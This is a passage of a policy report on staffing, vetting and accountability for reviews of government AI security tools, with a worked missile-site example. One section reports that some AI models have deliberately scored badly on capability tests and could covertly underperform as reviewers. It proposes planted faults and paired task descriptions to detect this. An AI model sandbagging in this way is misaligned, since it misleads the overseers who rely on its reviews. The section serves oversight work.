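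The High Court ruled in March 2021 that the process had been unfair. The Home Office had prejudged the second decision, and it should have told Kind the gist of MI5's concerns so that he could answer them. The judges were uneasy that an overseer had lost its preferred candidate largely because of reservations from the agency it oversaw. But they held that refusing him clearance was rational, and they rejected his human rights claim because losing the job had nothing to do with his private or family life. The government did not appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *Surveillance expert ‘unfairly’ refused job at intelligence regulator after MI5 intervened* (2021). By then more than three years had passed since the job offer, a period in which a software tool may go through many versions, and IPCO's attempt to appoint him had failed.

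The case for strict vetting is serious. Kind would have had access to large amounts of the most sensitive material from three agencies, and nobody can undo a leak. Vetting officers assess risk, so they don't have to show that a candidate will probably disclose anything. Kind's written reply did not say whether he now thought the earlier disclosures were wrong, although nobody had told him clearly that this was the issue. Reviewers of AI tools also learn things that an adversary could use. For example, a list of the containers that a surveillance classifier fails to recognise would help someone smuggle nuclear material past it.

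These are good reasons for MI5 to advise on clearances, but weaker ones for letting that advice decide when the candidate would be investigating MI5. Strict vetting also leaves fewer people available to review, and if it regularly excludes the agencies' critics, the remaining reviewers may be less inclined to doubt what an agency tells them.

A right of appeal would be the smallest change. Kind had none because he was an applicant, not an existing employee or office holder. He and Liberty, the civil liberties group that backed his case, have called for one. The Home Office had considered letting him go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel but decided against it. For the purposes of the case, the Home Office accepted that the panel can reconsider a decision on its merits, whereas a court mainly considers whether the decision was fair and rational.

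The government could instead let the watchdog accept the risk and appoint the candidate anyway. This would fit the general rule that the department concerned remains accountable for an appointment and for managing any vetting risks, as Jarvis (2026), a minister, told Parliament in *Public Appointments*. But since the row over Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, the government has moved the other way. It has suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule the recommendations of UK Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). A similar rule could have helped Kind if it had required the Home Office to follow recommendations to grant clearance as well as to refuse it, because the officer who recommended his clearance worked for that service.

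For senior watchdog posts, a judge or tribunal outside the Home Office and the agencies is probably the best choice to decide vetting. MI5 would present its concerns, the candidate would receive the gist of them, and a special advocate would test the secret part. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal has already handled vetting complaints against MI5 and GCHQ, giving an open and a closed judgment in *Vetting Issues* (2022). There are few such posts, so the cost would be small. Even the Home Office said in its 2018 paper that recruitment to IPCO needed a long-term strategy, because the department relies on assessments from an agency that IPCO oversees.

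Fulford, who was Commissioner when IPCO offered Kind the job, could recommend such a change in the review of the vetting system that he now chairs. The prime minister commissioned the review in April 2026 after the Mandelson case, and the UK government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) describes it as short. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Emily Thornberry, who chaired the inquiry for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026), said she didn't understand the delay.

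## How scarce are qualified reviewers?

Losing one good candidate, as IPCO lost Eric Kind, does more damage when few others could do the job. No government seems to publish a count of people qualified to review AI security tools, so the shortage has to be estimated by comparing the working time reviewers have with the time reviews need.

### One panel for 600 public bodies

Britain has the clearest figures. TAP's six members had contracts for a total of 120 days' work in 2025, and IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities. That comes to a fifth of a day a year for each authority, or about an hour and a half. IPCO now lists only five TAP members, so the total has probably fallen to 100 days.

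The ratio makes the shortage look worse than it is, because many of the 600 probably make little use of AI. Computer Weekly reports that over 130 of the inspections in 2023 took place at local authorities and 54 at prisons, compared with 38 at the intelligence agencies. If the panel spent all its inspection time (about 40 days) on the intelligence agencies, one member could attend each of the 38 inspections for a day, which is long enough to ask good questions but not to run a test.

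IPCO's workload is growing while its budget shrinks. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), and its budget for the following financial year was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. In October 2024 it cut the total time its judicial commissioners work from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, listed the growing use of AI among the new challenges, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. By law the home secretary, whose department is responsible for MI5, decides what staff IPCO needs, subject to Treasury approval.

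American capacity is harder to measure. The Pentagon's test office had 45 civilian positions in January 2026 to cover 173 programmes, and few of the people in them are likely to be AI specialists. CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people if the centre spent nothing on computing and each person cost an assumed $250,000 with overheads. There seem to be no public figures for AI vacancies at the audit offices.

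### What 100 reviews would take

The following estimate is illustrative. Suppose a government has 100 high-impact tools, and four specialists spend 30 days each on every tool. The reviews then take 12,000 working days, or about 55 people working 220 days a year. Developers also update their tools, and an update can make an old test worthless. If each tool has *u* updates a year, and a retest takes a fraction *r* of the original effort, the number of full-time reviewers is

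*N* = *T* × *s* × *d* × (1 + *u* × *r*) / *w*,

where *T* is the number of tools, *s* the specialists per tool, *d* the days each of them spends on it, and *w* the days a year a reviewer has for reviewing.

| Assumptions | Working days a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tools, 4 specialists, 30 days each, no retests | 12,000 | 55 |
| The same, but 20 days each | 8,000 | 36 |
| The same, but 60 days each | 24,000 | 109 |
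| 30 days each, but training and travel leave only 150 days a year for reviews | 12,000 | 80 |
| 30 days each, plus four retests a year at a quarter of the original effort | 24,000 | 109 |
| 30 days each, plus monthly retests at a quarter of the original effort | 48,000 | 218 |
| 300 tools, four retests a year, 150 days a year for reviews | 72,000 | 480 |
| Full reviews for 20 tools; one specialist spends 10 days on each of the other 80 | 3,200 | 15 |

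By the standard of the first row, TAP's 120 days would cover exactly one tool a year.

A range of 15 to 480 people is too wide for a hiring plan, and nobody outside the agencies can narrow it much, because the Defense Department and the intelligence community don't have to list their tools in the federal AI inventory. Monthly updates quadruple the work, so an agency that limits how often a tool can change, or works out which changes are too small to matter, saves more reviewers than most recruitment drives could supply. Sorting the tools by risk saves even more, but somebody has to do it well, because one specialist taking a quick look could easily pass a tool that deserved a full review.

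The government also needs the right mix of skills within that total. Each of the four specialisms has to supply 3,000 days, or about 14 people. If the government can find only ten suitable imagery analysts, and every tool needs one, it can finish no more than 73 reviews a year, however many statisticians it hires.

### Waiting for a clearance

A newly hired reviewer may also wait months for the clearance needed to see the tool. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 reports that American background investigations for the most sensitive jobs now take 60 days, down from 157. That figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time it takes to decide whether to grant the clearance after the investigation.

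A Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days under a newer method that counts all cases, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. The investigation accounts for 97 of those days and the decision for 126. The newer and older methods measure different things, so their figures don't show that the process has slowed down. But a candidate cares about the total wait, and a tool updated monthly would change about eight times in that period.

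The number of pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later, which may lengthen the wait. The older data may also be inaccurate, because GAO cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations which found that several had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took.

Most new government staff can start work after a preliminary decision, while the full check continues. A reviewer in that position could at least do the preparation that needs no secret material.

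### What happened to the arms control experts

In October 2023 the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the secretary of state, reported on AI and arms control. It identified three obstacles to getting AI skills into the department's arms control offices: companies pay much more than the government, they employ most of the experts, and some of the leading engineers are not American citizens. A bigger budget would help with pay but not with citizenship, because foreign engineers ordinarily can't get an American security clearance.

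In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the State Department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The same month the department laid off 1,350 people, and with earlier departures it was set to lose about 3,000 of its 18,000 domestic staff, according to The Dispatch. The layoffs also reached diplomats who work on technology, according to Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025).

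There was a reasonable case for the merger. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who runs the new structure, testified in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the old bureaus were often at odds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also thought the plan could make the department's arms control work more effective, but it asked what staff and money the new structure would get. The department had already reorganized these bureaus four times since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

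In a letter to Rubio published by the Office of Rep. Garamendi, members of Congress cited reports that the State Department's restructuring had led to the loss of senior experts in nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons. These experts would know what a realistic test case looks like. There is no obvious way to check how many remain, because no current staff figure for the merged bureau seems to be public. Two predecessor bureaus had about 325 staff between them around 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*.

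DiNanno also told the Senate that the merged bureau was working on President Trump's AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and hoped to have it "in the very near term". The bureau may therefore soon need people who can judge such a tool. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats also works on AI, but mainly on how adversaries misuse it.

It is unclear whether the advisory board still exists. The State Department's charter for it cites a law as its authority, which would make it harder to abolish than an ordinary committee, and there seems to have been no announcement of its closure. But a former member served from 2022 to 2025, according to her biography published by LCWINS, a network for women in national security. An administration can also leave a board legally in place but without members. The government formally ended about 160 advisory committees in fiscal 2025, and numerous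 others stopped meeting or lost all their members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.

### Ways to get more reviewers

Higher pay is the obvious remedy. Paying 55 reviewers $500,000 each, roughly what a senior engineer can earn at a leading AI company, would cost $27.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what the Pentagon expected to save by shrinking its test office. The difficulty is mostly political, since ordinary civil service pay scales don't allow such salaries and the reviewers would earn far more than the people they report to. Higher pay would probably also attract people who plan to return to a vendor, so the contracts would need a cooling-off period.

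Rotations can bring in people who don't want to leave their jobs for good. The National Academies' *Jefferson Science Fellowships*, open only to US citizens, place tenured university staff in the State Department for a year. A fellow who applied for a Top Secret clearance on arrival and waited the average 243 days would have four months left, enough for perhaps two or three reviews. Starting the vetting when the fellow is chosen would recover most of the lost time, as would letting former fellows keep their clearances and come back for a few weeks each year.

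The national laboratories could send reviewers who already have clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted person to a new job within the Defense Department takes up to two days, but it doesn't yet have a comparable figure for moves across the rest of the government. Laboratory scientists shouldn't review tools that their colleagues built, but they could review many others.

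A reserve of part-time experts works well for rare skills but badly for routine work. Supplying 12,000 days of work a year would take 55 full-time staff, or 600 part-time experts at TAP's 20 days each, all of whom would need clearances. A government might sensibly keep 30 or 40 part-time experts for questions its own staff can't answer, such as how a particular sensor fails.

Part-time advisers are also easy to dismiss. In April 2025 the Pentagon ended the service of all its advisory committee members, with case-by-case exceptions (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). A month earlier, Homeland Security had announced the end of several committees, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, 2025). A reserve of reviewers would need terms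 fixed by law, or the government could dismiss them right after an unwelcome finding.

Pooling looks more promising, because it makes better use of the people a government already has. Suppose ten agencies have ten tools each. An agency working alone needs 300 days a year from each of the four specialisms, which is too much for one person, so it hires two of each, or eight in all. Together the ten agencies employ 80 reviewers, while a shared team could do the same work with 56. If each agency keeps its own subject experts, because an expert on nuclear plants can't easily review face recognition, the total rises to 62. Members of a shared team can also notice mistakes that recur across agencies, and they don't depend on any one agency for promotion. But they would need access to every agency's secrets, which security officers have good reasons to dislike.

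Americans can't apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency or contractor has to sponsor them, normally for a particular job, so an independent expert may need sponsorship from the very agency under review. A watchdog or central office could remove this dependence by sponsoring a list of reviewers in advance. Even 600 applications would add only 0.4 percent to the current vetting backlog, so the government could process them first with little delay to other applicants.

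Accreditation helps an agency recognise competent reviewers, which matters when the buyer can't tell a good test from a bad one. It doesn't create new experts itself, though it might persuade more people to train. But few audits of complete AI systems have been published, so there is little to base a syllabus on, and an early exam could end up testing knowledge of paperwork. A practical test would be better. Examiners could give each candidate a tool with planted faults, such as test images included in the training data, and count how many the candidate finds. They would have to keep changing the faults, and they shouldn't exclude experienced inspectors who have never written a program.

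Pooling reviewers and granting security clearances early should probably come first, since neither requires a government to outbid AI companies for staff. A government with several hundred tools that change every month would still have too few reviewers.

### Can AI do some of the reviewing?

Much of a review is laborious work that AI models do quickly, such as reading logs, checking whether test cases appear in the training data, or writing code to rerun a test. The savings could be largest for retests. In the example with four updates a year, a government needs 109 reviewers if each retest takes a quarter of the original effort. If automation cut that to a twentieth of the original effort, the government would need about 65. Some of this automation needs only ordinary software, because a script can repeat a good test once people have designed it.

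Designing the test and judging the result are harder to hand over to AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An agency that chose its AI reviewer by benchmark score could therefore pick a model that does worse at the actual work.

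The trial should record which faults the model misses as well as how many. A model might run every standard test correctly and still not account for the tarpaulin over the cask. Language models also tend to favour their own writing when grading it against someone else's, which is a problem if the model has to compare its own draft with an inspector's objections.

More worryingly, a model might do poor work on purpose without saying so. In experiments, some models have deliberately scored badly on tests of their abilities when they had information that a high score would count against them. It is uncertain whether a model would do the same when reviewing somebody else's tool.

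The risk probably depends on the tool. Checking a safeguards camera is unlikely to conflict with a model's training, but checking a tool that ranks people for surveillance or proposes targets might. If a model openly refused, it would be inconvenient, but the agency could give the job to somebody else. Covert underperformance is worse because a poor review usually lists few faults, which makes it look like a review of a good tool.

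Reviewers can test for this as they test an inspector, by planting faults and counting how many the model reports. By the formula used for the Euratom tool, a model would have to find all 59 planted faults to support a claim that it misses fewer than 5 percent. Reviewers could also give the model the same task under two descriptions, one innocuous and one sensitive, and compare the results. Neither check is complete, since a model that recognised the planted faults could report those and neglect the rest. People would still have to redo a random sample of the work, and the staffing estimate should include those hours.

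## Who answers for the review and for the decision?

Even if a government has enough security-cleared reviewers and gives them the evidence, a bad decision can end with nobody to blame, because the minister relied on the agency, the agency relied on the review, and the reviewers only gave advice. To prevent this, everyone involved has to agree beforehand who answers for what.

*Accountability and oversight in the Dutch intelligence and security domains* (2024) defines accountability as a duty to explain and justify one's actions to a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an oversight board. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose a penalty. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government falsely accused vulnerable families of fraud. The tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check, but Mark Rutte's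 cabinet had to answer to parliament and resign.

### Three responsibilities

The official who acts on a tool's output is responsible for the decision, which includes weighing the other evidence and the consequences of being wrong. The agency is responsible for the tool. It has to choose a suitable one, use it only under the conditions in which it was tested, train the users, keep logs and act on known faults. Reviewers are responsible for the quality of the review, which means doing the tests they describe, calculating the results correctly and stating what they could not check.

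Even the score at which a satellite search tool flags a site involves an official, the agency and the reviewers. That score determines how many false alarms the government accepts in order to miss fewer weapons plants, so the official should decide the trade-off. The agency then picks a score to achieve it, and the reviewers measure whether it does. If an engineer alone picks the score, nobody who answers to voters has made the choice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the term "value laundering" for hiding a contestable choice of values inside an apparently neutral system.

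An official can shift responsibility by announcing that the tool "passed an independent review". But a good review establishes roughly how often the tool is wrong, and the tool can still be wrong about the site in question. An agency can keep quiet about a fault and later blame the reviewers for missing it, or blame the analyst who made the final decision, even if the analyst looked at the image for only thirty seconds. Reviewers can write a report so vague that it fits any outcome, or complain about missing data only after something goes wrong.

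A short statement of permitted use would make it harder to use a review to justify decisions it doesn't support. It might read: "This review supports using version 4.2 to choose desert sites for analysts to examine. It does not support identifying any site as a missile base." Anyone who cited the review to justify a decision would have to quote the statement.

### Terms to settle before the review starts

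A legislature, court or watchdog, rather than the agency that uses the tool, should control the reviewers' appointment, pay and dismissal. It should also fix their budget for several years so that nobody can cut it after a bad finding. Protection from dismissal has become harder to provide in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably applies to other commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding rules. The court didn't define the limits of executive power, so it is uncertain whether Congress can protect the members of a board that only reviews and advises.

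Reviewers should declare any work for the agency, the vendor or its competitors, and should not review tools that they or a recent employer built. A waiting period of a year or two before a reviewer can join the vendor would make it harder to trade a lenient review for a job. Because so few people are qualified, it makes sense to bar reviewers with conflicts only from reviewing the tools concerned.

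Britain has good reason to want **penalties for misleading a reviewer** after MI5 gave IPCO false assurances. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would create a duty of candour. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 football stadium disaster that the police covered up. Public bodies and officials would have to tell an inquiry if they had relevant information and help it even at the expense of their own position, and failure to comply could be a crime (Ministry of Justice, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). A dispute over whether the bill should cover spies delayed it until the government agreed to include the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for sensitive information (Lawless, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026). It had still not become law in late October (PoliticsHome, *The Hillsborough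 Law is not being scrutinsed enough*, 2026).

The duty would apply to public inquiries and coroners' investigations, so it would not automatically cover an IPCO inspection or a software review. Ministers could extend it to other investigations by regulation, and reviews of security tools would be a sensible addition. Criminal penalties are less useful when a false statement passes through several people who all believe it, so a named official should also sign the agency's factual answers and explain how they were checked.

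A reviewer who disagrees with the others should be able to attach a written dissent, including a different estimate of the error rate. Nobody should be able to cut the dissent from the summary sent to the minister. An agency's own testers need a legal way to take classified evidence to a watchdog if they think a manager has softened their results.

Reviewers need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes. Without it, good candidates may refuse the work, reviewers may avoid definite conclusions, and a reviewer accused of negligence might be unable to use secret evidence in their defence. The protection should not cover reviewers who fabricate tests or conceal conflicts of interest. Someone wrongly arrested because of an AI tool should be able to claim compensation from the state, whatever the review concluded.

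### A watchdog that has to persuade

The agency also needs a deadline for answering a finding. The American nuclear weapons programme has worked with one for decades. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. The board cannot make rules or impose fines. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes the legal requirements meant to make the board's advice hard to ignore. Its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the department must give them "prompt and unfettered access". The board publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must reply in writing.

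The procedure has several steps:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft, and the department has 30 days to comment. A senior manager leads this work, according to the Department of Energy's *Desk Reference*. The board can skip the draft in an emergency or if the matter is classified, according to PolicyRisk's *§2286d Board Recommendations*, a summary of the law.
2. Once the board publishes the final recommendation, the secretary has 45 days to respond and may reject all or part of it, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE M 140.1-1B Interface with the DNFSB*.
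3. If the secretary rejects anything, the board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
4. The secretary then makes a final decision and gives reasons, as the Department of Energy (2021) did in a dispute over its nuclear safety rules.

That dispute shows how slow the process can be. In June 2020 the Department of Energy rejected eight of the recommendation's eleven elements, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg in 'Draft Final' Form* (2020). The department published its final decision in November 2021, and in June 2022 it produced a plan for carrying out what it had accepted. The board did get a plan from a department that had first rejected most of its advice, but two years is too long for software that changes every month. A finding about an AI tool might need a reply within 14 days, or within 48 hours if the tool is informing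 a decision about force.

The board's access has also depended on the department. In 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The two later signed a memorandum to settle their differences.

The board needs three of its five members for a quorum but has had only one since October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Without a quorum it can't issue recommendations, but its staff of about 110 can still inspect sites and require reports from the department. By mid-2026 the president had nominated nobody to fill the empty seats, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group.

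The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress could limit a president's control over commissions. Such a rule may work for a commission that regulates companies, because a commission without enough members can't be used against anyone. For a watchdog, the rule increases the president's control, because a president who dislikes its findings can block them by leaving seats empty. Congress made this easier in 2019, when it stopped most of the safety board's members from staying on after their terms ended. A board that reviews AI tools would need the opposite rule, and its senior staff should be able to issue technical findings while seats are empty.

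### Should reviewers be able to block a tool?

Private advice works well early on, when an agency is still willing to describe a half-built tool, but the agency can ignore it without consequence. Publishing the advice makes it harder to ignore, though the unclassified version of a finding may be too vague to embarrass anyone. An official quoted by The Spokesman-Review said the safety board "operates with the power of persuasion", which depends partly on who is listening. Reviewers with a veto could stop the agency from using the tool.

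The argument for giving reviewers a veto is strongest for tools whose misses nobody notices and for tools that propose people to attack. Proof that the reviewers were right will never appear for the first kind and will come too late for the second. A veto also makes the agency produce the evidence, because an agency that needs approval will look for its test records. Reviewers who can only object have to extract those records themselves. Britain already lets judges refuse surveillance warrants, and the Dutch watchdog can have some datasets destroyed.

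There are several arguments against giving reviewers a veto. An agency that needs their approval can use it as an excuse. Reviewers also know more about the tool than about the alternative. If they block a tool that misses 5 percent of events, the work may go back to inspectors who miss 10 percent. A veto could also make reviewers more lenient, because they will be easy to blame if they block a tool and an attack follows, but probably nobody will find out if they approve a tool that misses things. In the United States, a veto also carries a legal risk. The power to stop an agency looks more like executive power than the power to advise does, which might make the reviewers easier to dismiss.

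A narrower power would keep most of the benefit. Reviewers could stop a tool only for reasons an outsider can check, such as the lack of a realistic test, missing logs, or an agency's refusal to hand over evidence. If their only objection was that the error rate was too high, the head of the agency could overrule them by signing a statement of reasons, which would go to the watchdog and a legislative committee within three days. The override would lapse after 90 days. In an emergency, the agency could act first and sign afterwards.

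Such an override resembles the waivers in the 2024 White House framework but would expire sooner. Someone who did not choose the tool should sign it. The government should also publish the number of overrides, because an agency that signs one every 90 days is in effect ignoring its reviewers.

### The "Fourth Settlement"

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, wants to give agencies a legal reward for good audits. Caputo's article argues that American administrative law has gone through three settlements since 1887. In each, Congress and the courts let expert agencies deal with new technology and tried to keep some control over them. Judges couldn't check the experts' reasoning, so they checked procedure, and the procedures piled up until they became a burden. The proposed fourth settlement would make agencies' AI systems auditable.

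Its basis is a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, and how much discretion people have in practice
- where its training and operating data came from
- its measured performance, including for different groups
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the results
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse
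- what explanations it can give, and their known limits
- every change to it
- who owns it and who can authorise changes
- the vendor's terms, including anything the vendor keeps secret

A "material" change would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo would look at whether an update changes the outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effect on particular groups or the basic design of the model. For security tools, the list should also include changes in how people use the model. In *Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, given to a House committee for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Laperruque (2024) recommends testing tools with the settings staff will actually use and adapting the tests when settings or scenarios change. If an agency lowers the flagging score or uses the tool on a different country, the old error rates no longer apply,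 even though the model file is unchanged.

Outcomes should be measured before and after each update, but this works badly when real cases are rare. Suppose a tool caught all 59 events in its test set, and an update raises its true miss rate from zero to 1 percent. The chance that it still catches all 59 is 0.99^59, or 55 percent, so the test would show no change more than half the time. Retraining, a new sensor or a new type of target should therefore trigger at least a partial review even if the scores look the same.

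Courts would then practise "deference to audit". If an agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification, a judge would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

The presumption is only as reliable as the auditors, because judges can check that a dossier exists but not that it is accurate. Caputo proposes three sources of auditors. Agencies would have internal audit units, though Caputo concedes that these may lack independence and share their colleagues' blind spots. GAO, inspectors general and the Commerce Department's AI testing body would audit from outside, with more technical staff than they have now. A central office, perhaps in OMB, would focus on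 the systems that affect people most. GAO has the best claim to independence because it is the only one of these that doesn't answer to the president.

Reviewers would have plenty of work. Caputo cites a federal inventory that lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, and leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If four specialists spent 30 days each on every high-impact use, one round of reviews would occupy 243 people for a year. Caputo hopes that costs will grow more slowly than the systems do, since auditors can reuse tests and automate some of the work. Caputo also accepts that the proposal fails if costs grow as fast as the systems, in which case the dossier would be another layer of paperwork.

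### Does the scheme survive classification?

Secrecy would weaken the records least. A dossier can be kept secret, and an agency needs a change log even more when few people know the tool exists. For vendors' trade secrets, Caputo suggests that courts order disclosure to the judge and the challengers' experts under a protective order. A similar arrangement could give security-cleared advocates access to state secrets. A judge who approves secret surveillance could also ask for the dossier before relying on a tool that flagged someone as suspicious.

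Enforcement is much weaker for security decisions than in Caputo's scheme, where people who lose a benefit or face a new rule can challenge the dossier in court. People who end up on a secret list usually don't know there is anything to challenge. Courts are also very unlikely to decide whether a government should have accused another state of breaking a treaty. Deference to audit could therefore do harm in secret, because it creates a presumption in the agency's favour and there may be nobody to rebut it.

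Security agencies should have to meet a stricter condition, earning the presumption only if an outside auditor has rerun the main tests. A watchdog or legislative committee with access to the dossier would take the place of the plaintiff. To inform the public, Laperruque proposed in testimony that officials be required to consider declassifying every assessment of a tool's effectiveness, and to publish an unclassified summary if the redactions made an assessment impossible to follow. Congress already requires something similar for important opinions of the surveillance court.

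### A suspected missile site

In an invented case, two rival states have a treaty that requires them to declare their missile bases. One of them runs an image-analysis tool over satellite pictures of the other, and the tool flags an undeclared fenced site in an old quarry.

In tests, the tool found 18 of 20 known missile bases (90 percent). The reviewers disagree about false alarms. Reviewer A ran it on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless locations, and it flagged three (0.1 percent). Reviewer B ran it on 200 harmless quarries, mines and depots, which look more like missile bases, and it flagged four (2 percent).

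Before the flag, analysts would have guessed that one fenced quarry in a hundred hides a base, which is odds of 1 to 99. To update the odds, they multiply them by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

- With A's figure, 1/99 × 0.90/0.001 ≈ 9.1, a probability of about 90 percent.
- With B's figure, 1/99 × 0.90/0.02 ≈ 0.45, a probability of about 31 percent.

Both reviewers calculated correctly, but B's figure is the relevant one because the site is a quarry. That figure is uncertain, since four false alarms in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent, which would put the probability of a base between 15 and 62 percent. The probability depends just as much on the analysts' first guess at how many such quarries hide a base. If only one in a thousand does, B's figure gives a probability of about 4 percent.

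| Stage | Who does what | Who is told | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Minister decides how many false alarms are tolerable; agency sets the score; reviewers test the tool | Minister and watchdog | Dossier, permitted uses, any dissent |
| Flag | Duty officer checks that the tool and its settings match the reviewed version | Head of imagery analysis | Image, score, model version |
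| Image check | Two analysts judge the site separately, one of them unaware of the flag | Head of the agency | Both opinions, written before the analysts confer |
| Dispute | A and B explain their tests; agency replies within 48 hours | Minister's office and watchdog | Both rates, and what evidence would settle the matter |
| Advice | Head of the agency signs an assessment with both probabilities and says which applies | Minister, diplomats, defence staff | The full text, including the other evidence |
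| Decision | Minister chooses what to do and signs the reasons | Cabinet and a cleared legislative committee | How much weight the tool's flag carried |
| Follow-up | Agency looks for new evidence; watchdog checks the file | The same committee, and allies who received the claim | Outcome, corrections, whether a new review is due |

At 31 percent, the minister has good reason to order more pictures and to ask the rival government about the site in private. But she also has an informant's report of missile transporters near the quarry, and a summit begins in four days. She decides to accuse the rival government publicly. The file has to record whether the analysts had already used the informant's report in reaching their guess of one in a hundred, because if they had, she has counted it twice.

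### The accusation proves wrong

Inspectors visit the quarry and find a mining company's store of explosives. The minister tells parliament that the tool had passed an independent review. Whether the review is a defence depends on what is in the file.

If the agency gave her the 31 percent figure and she announced the base as a fact, she answers for it. The review permitted the agency to use the tool to choose sites for analysts, and she used it as proof. In Britain, a separate offence might also apply if the Hillsborough bill becomes law. The Ministry of Justice says an official would commit it by intentionally or recklessly misleading the public in a way they knew, or ought to have known, was seriously improper. An honest misjudgement wouldn't qualify. The maximum sentence would be two years, according to a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief.

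If the agency passed on only the 90 percent figure, the head of the agency is responsible for the omission, even if nobody lied, because B's result was in the dossier and leaving it out changed the advice. The same applies if the agency failed to tell her that its starting guess already included the informant's report.

The reviewers answer for an error if they caused it. Suppose B had never tested quarries and A's report had given 0.1 percent as the false alarm rate for every kind of site. A would have to correct the report, and somebody else should check A's other reviews. If A had clearly stated that the test used random locations, whoever applied the result to a quarry would be at fault.

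A wrong accusation may also be nobody's fault. Accusations that are 90 percent likely to be right will still be wrong one time in ten, and a minister may reasonably take that risk if waiting is dangerous. The watchdog should judge her by what she knew when she decided. It should also examine a random sample of accusations that proved correct, since some may have been right by luck despite bad advice.

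The minister should then withdraw the accusation in front of the same audience and inform the allies who repeated it. The agency should search its logs for every other quarry or mine that this version of the tool flagged, and tell anyone who received a report based on one of those flags. If the agency retrains the tool to recognise explosives stores, that is a material change, and the reviewers will need to test it on a new set of quarries that were not used in training.
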